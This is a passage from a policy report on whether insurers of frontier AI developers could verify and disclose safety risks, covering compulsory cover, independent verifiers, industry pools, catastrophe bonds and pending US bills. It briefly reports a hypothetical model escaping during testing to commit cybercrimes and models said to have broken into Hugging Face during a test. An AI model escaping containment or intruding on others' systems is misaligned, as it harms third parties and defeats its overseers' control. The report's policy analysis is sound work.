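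This is consistent with the payout example, in which the liability insurer cares most about the smallest accident. Trout calls any rare accident that costs more than $100 million a catastrophe, so the term includes losses that insurers can pay in full. An insurer adds little for smaller accidents that hurt a developer's own customers, because the developer already has a commercial reason to prevent them. It can add most when accidents are too rare for the developer to take seriously but still small enough for the insurer to pay for.

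### Trout's conditions and his verdict on frontier AI

Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, thinks insurers can make their customers safer when those customers would otherwise take too little care, but he does not claim that insurers generally do so. Whether they succeed in such cases depends, in his view, on who buys the insurance, who sells it and what it covers. The table applies his main conditions to the leading AI developers.

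| Condition | Why it helps | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few large policyholders | The insurer can afford to examine each one | Yes |
| High policy limits | Insurers say that policies above about $100 million get far more of their attention | Unclear, since the size of OpenAI's cover is disputed |
| A specialised insurer, ideally one its policyholders own | It has more expertise, and its owners benefit from preventing losses | No; the specialists mostly cover deployers |
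| Little competition between insurers | The insurer keeps the benefit of its own safety research | No dominant insurer |
| Clear and strict liability | Preventing harm saves the insurer more than hiring better lawyers | No; there are few court decisions to go by |
| Claims that arrive soon after the mistake | The insurer can connect careless behaviour to its cost | Sometimes |

The condition about competition conflicts with Weil's argument, which relies on rival insurers to punish a bad estimate. A monopoly insurer can invest in research without competitors taking the benefit, but it can also overcharge for years. Strict liability also matters more with a monopolist. If developers pay only when they fall below the industry's usual standard of care, an insurer that covers all of them may prefer that standard to stay low, because raising it would expose more of its clients to lawsuits.

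Insurers also cannot ask about a danger they have not thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. During the pandemic, many insurers similarly discovered that they were covering businesses closed by lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers price recognised dangers fairly well, even with little data, but fail badly with those they have not recognised. He adds that governments did not foresee these events either.

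Many of the dangers of AI are familiar. Trout's December 2025 paper gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, though with much less serious results. An insurer that had read the paper could have asked developers how they isolated their tests.

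He concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer but probably won't if governments leave the market alone. He thinks insurers could help correct several problems. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and start-up founders tend to be overconfident. A disaster at one company could also turn the public against all of them, yet no developer can make its rivals act safely. An insurer that covered several developers would have no stake in which of them won the race, and it would lose money if any of them had a serious accident. But few developers want to buy catastrophe cover and few insurers want to sell it, so he thinks governments would have to require it.

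Trout also answers Schwarcz and Wolff's point that insurers will struggle to set prices for individual developers. He says a government agency would struggle too, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. An insurer can also require a precaution it cannot price, as cyber insurers now do with multifactor authentication. An AI insurer might refuse to cover agents that lack protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. This is a fair reply for precautions that experts already agree on, but it is less helpful where they don't know which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff think that is true of much of AI safety.

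### Weil on extreme risks

Weil accepts much of what the payout example implies. He says an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a disaster is extreme and very unlikely, so these risks will hardly affect the premium. He also grants that "risk-bearing is necessary for good verification, but it is not sufficient". He would therefore add other rules to compulsory insurance, including public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

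He still expects insurance to reduce those risks indirectly, because many precautions work against both ordinary accidents and disasters. Better security makes models harder to steal, closer monitoring catches misbehaving agents, and stronger containment keeps a model under test off other companies' systems. He points to the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the kinds of weaknesses involved could also lead to something much worse.

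This overlap could be valuable. Suppose, in the example, that the liability insurer makes the developer improve its monitoring, which halves the risk of the $100 million accident and saves the insurer $5 million a year. If the same monitoring also makes the trillion-dollar disaster 10% less likely, society gains another $10 million a year, twice what the insurer saves, even if the insurer knows nothing about the disaster.

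How much an insurer's interest in solvency overlaps with safety depends on which claims it pays. An insurer that mostly pays for damage AI agents do to customers' systems will want better monitoring and containment. One that mostly pays for copyright claims and bad advice from chatbots will want better records of training data and more cautious answers, which do little to prevent a disaster. Neither has much reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a model could fail that test badly for years without causing a claim.

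## Rules that would make insurers verify and disclose

Insurers that can stay solvent without examining AI developers might not examine them unless the law requires it. Several proposals would change the law to encourage such examination, either by exposing insurers to larger losses or by giving them better information. Few specify who else would see what the insurers learn.

### Compulsory insurance with a duty to disclose

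Weil wants governments to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers, or outside evaluators working for them, would assess each model on the computing power used to train it, its safety test results and how widely the developer had deployed it. They would reassess a developer that released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download.

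Because premiums reveal little about extreme risks, Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He points out that American insurers already file their prices and policy wording with state regulators. But unusual commercial risks often go to "surplus lines" insurers, which are exempt from most of these filing rules. A filed price also doesn't reveal what the insurer found when it assessed the risk.

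Weil does not specify who would receive the assessments or what would make one false. If an insurer puts the chance of a $5 billion accident at 1% and the accident happens, the estimate may still have been right. A court could more easily judge a statement of fact, such as a claim to have reviewed the latest test results. Insurers that feared being sued over their estimates might give ranges so wide that no event could contradict them. A disclosure duty would therefore be more useful if it made insurers record which version of a model they examined, what access they had and what they found.

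Weil has also argued that courts should award punitive damages after near misses, to reflect the disaster that could have followed. If an intrusion had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the court would add $100 million to the damages. This would make near misses expensive but also give developers a strong reason to hide them. It might not affect insurers in California, where the law bars them from paying a policyholder's punitive damages.

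### Verification organisations whose findings insurers could use

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would examine developers without insuring them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for certification by competing private bodies authorised by the government. In return, the law would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom later funded the CSIS paper, which also supports the idea.

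This protection would weaken insurers as a check. If nobody can sue a certified developer when a customer uses its model for a cyberattack, the developer's insurer has no reason to ask about such attacks. An Ohio bill, HB 628, would give developers less protection. It would presume that a certified developer was not liable for the risks an IVO had verified, but a plaintiff could overcome that presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had misled the IVO or had hidden a danger it discovered later. Developers would have a strong reason to tell the IVO the truth, because a developer that lied could lose this defence in every lawsuit about that risk.

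The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would produce more information. Its July text would require a developer to retain a licensed IVO if the developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would report its findings, what the developer should fix and any limits on its access. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether the response was adequate.

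These reports would go to the developer and to a new Under Secretary at the Department of Commerce. Insurers would not receive them directly, but an insurer could demand the developer's copy as a condition of cover.

But an insurer could not rely on the IVO's verdict alone. The IVO would examine only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The spoiled vaccines in the warehouse example fall far below that threshold. The IVO would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model worth $50 billion a year to the public could pass with expected losses of $10 billion, which would alarm an insurer. The insurer would need the detailed findings to set its own price.

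Weil compares IVOs with credit rating agencies. CSIS argues in reply that IVOs would need a public licence, whereas nobody supervised the agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission did begin supervising them in 2007, but too late to prevent the financial crisis. CSIS adds that Connecticut's law and the Ohio bill bar IVO staff from owning shares in the companies they verify, but IVOs would still have a financial incentive to keep those companies as clients.

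The July text is better on this point, because an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Insurers could reinforce this by refusing reports from IVOs whose approved models kept causing claims. Both penalties depend on someone discovering the mistake, which may not happen when the danger is rare.

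Even a diligent independent verification organization (IVO) could be deceived. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance that an audit of a developer could provide. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now anyone who relies on an audit also relies partly on the developer's honesty.

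### How nuclear power shares its losses and its ratings

American nuclear power already combines compulsory insurance, shared losses and private inspections. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must carry liability insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of the country's roughly 95 large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. In a $5 billion accident, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay about $47 million for each reactor.

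The two layers together provide about $16 billion. CSIS describes the federal government as backing both, and in 1957 the government did promise up to $500 million. But for large reactors, the Act now caps liability at the two layers' total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle damages above it.

Each nuclear plant owner would have to pay for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to care how safely the others operate. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant and rates it from 1 (the best) to 5. The ratings are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare.

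These ratings affect premiums, according to the presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The insurer that uses them, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by its policyholders and covers damage to their own plants. American Nuclear Insurers covers liability to the public and has its own ratings. The best-known link between INPO's ratings and insurance therefore concerns the owners' property rather than their neighbours' safety, although the same failures threaten both. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a bad rating costs a plant because they do not see the ratings.

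A court case explains much of the secrecy. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to release INPO's reports on safety incidents. The reports drew on candid comments from plant staff, and INPO had given them to the regulator on condition that it kept them private. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold them, reasoning that disclosure would make it harder for the government to get such information voluntarily. The case concerned incident reports, but the argument about candour also applies to plant ratings.

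An AI version of the shared layer would be split among far fewer companies. According to CSIS, a report by AIUC, Aon and others outlines about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $4 billion for a rival's accident, about 24 times what the owner of one reactor could owe, so they would have good reason to inspect one another.

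AI developers would also have more to hide from one another than reactor owners do. Reactor owners traditionally sold electricity in separate regions, so an owner lost nothing by warning another about a faulty valve. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a test report on an unreleased model could show a rival what the model can do and when it might go on sale. Reactor owners also answer to a federal regulator with inspectors at every plant, so INPO has never been the only check on them.

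### Mutuals and joint underwriting

Trout wants governments to make catastrophe cover compulsory. He would encourage developers to meet the requirement by forming a mutual and would not let them use their own captives. He also favours strict liability, under which developers pay whether or not they were careless. This might make them more candid, because an embarrassing internal report does less damage in court when the company has to pay anyway.

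A mutual's staff could see each member's tests and incidents, and its owners would benefit directly from preventing losses. If the developers reviewed one another's incidents, as AIUC's founders suggest, rivals would see some of this evidence too. Ball warns that competitors who share such information directly risk breaking antitrust law, and suggests using a third party. The mutual's staff could be that third party, warning every member about a flaw without naming the developer that found it. With only five members, though, the others could probably guess which developer it was.

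The members would also own the insurer that sets their standards. They would have a reason to object if one of them behaved recklessly, because they would share the cost. But if they all thought a test was too slow or expensive, nobody inside the mutual would have much reason to insist on it. Outsiders would not learn that the members had dropped it unless the mutual had to report it.

In joint underwriting, several ordinary insurers would each take a share of a developer's policy and use the same team of inspectors, as the members of American Nuclear Insurers do. This would spread the cost of evaluations and keep the evidence away from rival developers. But if the inspectors missed a danger, all the insurers would miss it.

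### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Daniel Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that investors could provide the cover instead of insurers. A developer would set up a separate company to sell bonds and hold the proceeds in safe assets, and would pay the investors interest every year. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the company would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.

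Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand an extra four to six times that amount because nobody knows the true risk. A developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The public would learn more from these bonds than from most of the other proposals. Developers would have to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits. An independent index would score each developer's safety, and developers with better scores would pay less interest. Reti and Weil add that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

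The interest rate would be an ambiguous signal, however. With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of five, the developer pays 12%. If the rate rises to 16%, investors may expect to lose 2.7% a year, or may still expect to lose 2% but have become more nervous. They would be especially nervous about these bonds because an AI disaster would probably also hit their technology shares.

If developers paid for the index, it could also repeat the failure Weil criticises in IVOs. Investors might not prevent this, since many relied on credit ratings before 2008 even though their own money was at stake.

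The bonds would also need a rule for deciding when a disaster had happened. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster, but the event may not amount to a disaster and the developer may hold the only records of it. The proposal suggests combining the two, so that the event moves the money into a protected account and a court ruling releases it. The bonds could instead pay out when AI losses across the industry passed a certain level. Nobody would have to prove whose model was responsible, but each developer would have less to gain from being careful.

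### A government backstop with conditions

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and a federal backstop for disasters, which is a government promise to cover losses above what private insurers will bear. The proposal includes eligibility criteria that the government could adapt to require insurers to examine the developers they cover and report what they find.

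The UK's top-up scheme of 2009 shows how weak such a condition can be. Insurers only had to sign the Statement of Principles, and so few businesses bought the extra cover that exclusion would hardly have hurt an insurer. An AI backstop would give the government more influence if insurance were compulsory, since insurers might be unwilling to sell the required cover without the backstop. The government would also need to check every year that insurers were meeting the condition. If it discovered after a disaster that an insurer had skipped its inspections, it could pay the victims and recover the money from the insurer.

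Backstops can make everyone less careful. According to CSIS, the report by AIUC, Aon and others cites evidence that the American backstop for terrorism insurance has had this effect and works as a subsidy. CSIS therefore prefers the nuclear model, in which the industry pays first. It also notes that Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, expect AI insurance to develop without government help, as cyber insurance did. CSIS answers that if they are right, the backstop will cost nothing because it will never pay out. But even a backstop that never pays out could lead insurers to ask fewer questions.

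The law would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance to help prevent long disputes over coverage. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, partly over whether it was an act of war. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

The government would also need to know which losses private insurers already cover. CSIS wants regulators to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. Lloyd's of London began imposing a similar rule for cyber risks in 2019. Regulators and customers could use the declarations to find gaps in coverage, but not to tell whether any model was safe.

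### Where the bills stand

None of the main American measures is known to require insurance.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check developers | Does it require insurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised, not law | Licensed IVOs, under the July text | Not in the July text |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | No such requirement reported |
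| California SB 813 | Failed this session | Private bodies accredited by the state | No |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Law; pilot starts in July 2027 | Up to five licensed IVOs, for companies that volunteer | No |

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes nine sections, none of them about insurance. Weil thinks a single amendment could connect the bill's verification system to compulsory insurance.

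The July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the newsletter Transformer reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws or set binding federal safety standards.

Transformer also describes a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Their insurers would then have more to lose, and so more reason to examine the models, even without an insurance requirement. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

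Connecticut's pilot would give a certificate some weight as evidence in court but would not shield the company completely. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could go further without a new law, by encouraging insurers to charge less for AI systems that meet a recognised standard.

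### An illustrative statement for AI insurers

The table below adapts the 2009 Statement of Principles to insurers that cover AI developers or deployers. The wording is illustrative, and no insurer or government has proposed it. The second column is based on published summaries of the Statement.

| Subject | What the 2009 Statement promised | Illustrative clause for AI insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A general account for policyholders | We will publish the kinds of evidence we consider and say which can change the price or the cover. |
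| Evidence | Buyers and policyholders should disclose the buyer's finances | We will ask for the name, date, model version and result of each safety test, any planned tests left unfinished, and all serious incidents and near misses. We will check a sample ourselves or through an independent evaluator. |
| How current it must be | No time limit | We will not rely on evidence more than six months old, or on evidence from before a major change to the model or a serious incident. |
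| Refusals and cuts | Reasons for policyholders who ask | We will give written reasons within ten working days to the policyholder and to the developer whose model we assessed. |
| Appeals | A prompt decision | Either may correct our facts or appeal within 14 days. An evaluator who took no part in the first decision will settle technical disputes within a further 14 days. |
| Confidentiality | No specific promise | We will use private evidence only for underwriting, claims and reports to regulators. We will not show it to the developer's rivals or investors. |
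| Regulators | No reports | We will send our full assessments to the regulator, and report any immediate danger to life within 24 hours. |
| The public | An aim of keeping UK companies trading | Each year we will publish which developers we assessed, when, and how much access we had, along with our total refusals, appeals and successful appeals. |

The clause on refusals corrects the biggest omission of 2009, when the insurers promised buyers no explanation. A developer is most likely to notice a mistake about its own model, so it should hear the reasons even when the policyholder is a deployer. The deployer would get a less detailed answer, such as "the model did not meet our standard for resisting hidden instructions". This would help the deployer choose another model or add a safeguard without revealing how to carry out the attack.

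The time limit and the right to correct facts resemble recommendations by Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The six-month limit matches the longest gap between reports under the July text of the FRONTIER Act. It may still be too long for a model that changes every few weeks, so a major change would also make the evidence out of date.

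An insurer could sign all of this and still do little checking, because "a sample" might mean one test out of a hundred. Its regulator would have to inspect some assessments and be able to punish an insurer that broke its promises. A developer that is not the policyholder could refuse to take part, as McCain did, unless a law or its contract with the deployer required it to answer. In that case, the insurer could at least publish that it had received no access.

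### Confidentiality or publication

Publishing insurers' assessments would let other people check their accuracy. Suppose an insurer gives each of five developers a 5% chance of a serious accident each year. Over eight years, it should expect about two accidents among them. If there are eight, the insurer almost certainly underestimated the risk, because the chance of eight or more would be less than one in a thousand if its estimates were right. Researchers would need the original estimates to make this comparison. The comparison would not work for disasters, which are too rare.

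Publication would also make it harder for an insurer to judge a developer more leniently in public than in private. Experts could ask why two insurers reached very different conclusions from the same tests. Customers could choose safer models, and people harmed by an accident could find out whether the insurer or the developer had known about the danger.

If insurers had to publish their assessments, developers might test less or give insurers milder reports. Some lawyers already soften security audits for fear of lawsuits, and a published assessment would be available to every plaintiff. Full publication could also help attackers by showing them which safeguards had failed.

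Assessments can be published in part. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outsiders summaries or redacted versions, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. A regulator with several years of full assessments could compare each insurer's estimates with what happened and publish the comparison without the underlying tests. This would reveal a careless insurer without making developers much less candid. The public would have to trust the regulator's analysis instead of the insurer's own account.

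Delaying publication could also help. Insurers might publish an assessment two years after the developer withdraws the model, when the results have little commercial value and the developer has had time to fix the flaws. Models go out of date quickly, so researchers would wait less time than for most products. But a developer could face lawsuits over an old model for years, and a flaw in one model may survive in its successor, so the regulator would need the power to withhold particular details.

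There are so few leading developers that leaving out their names would hide little. The illustrative statement therefore names the developers an insurer has assessed but gives only totals for refusals, counting developers and deployers together. Even so, if a developer appeared on the list one year and not the next, people would ask why, as suppliers did when Euler Hermes withdrew its cover.
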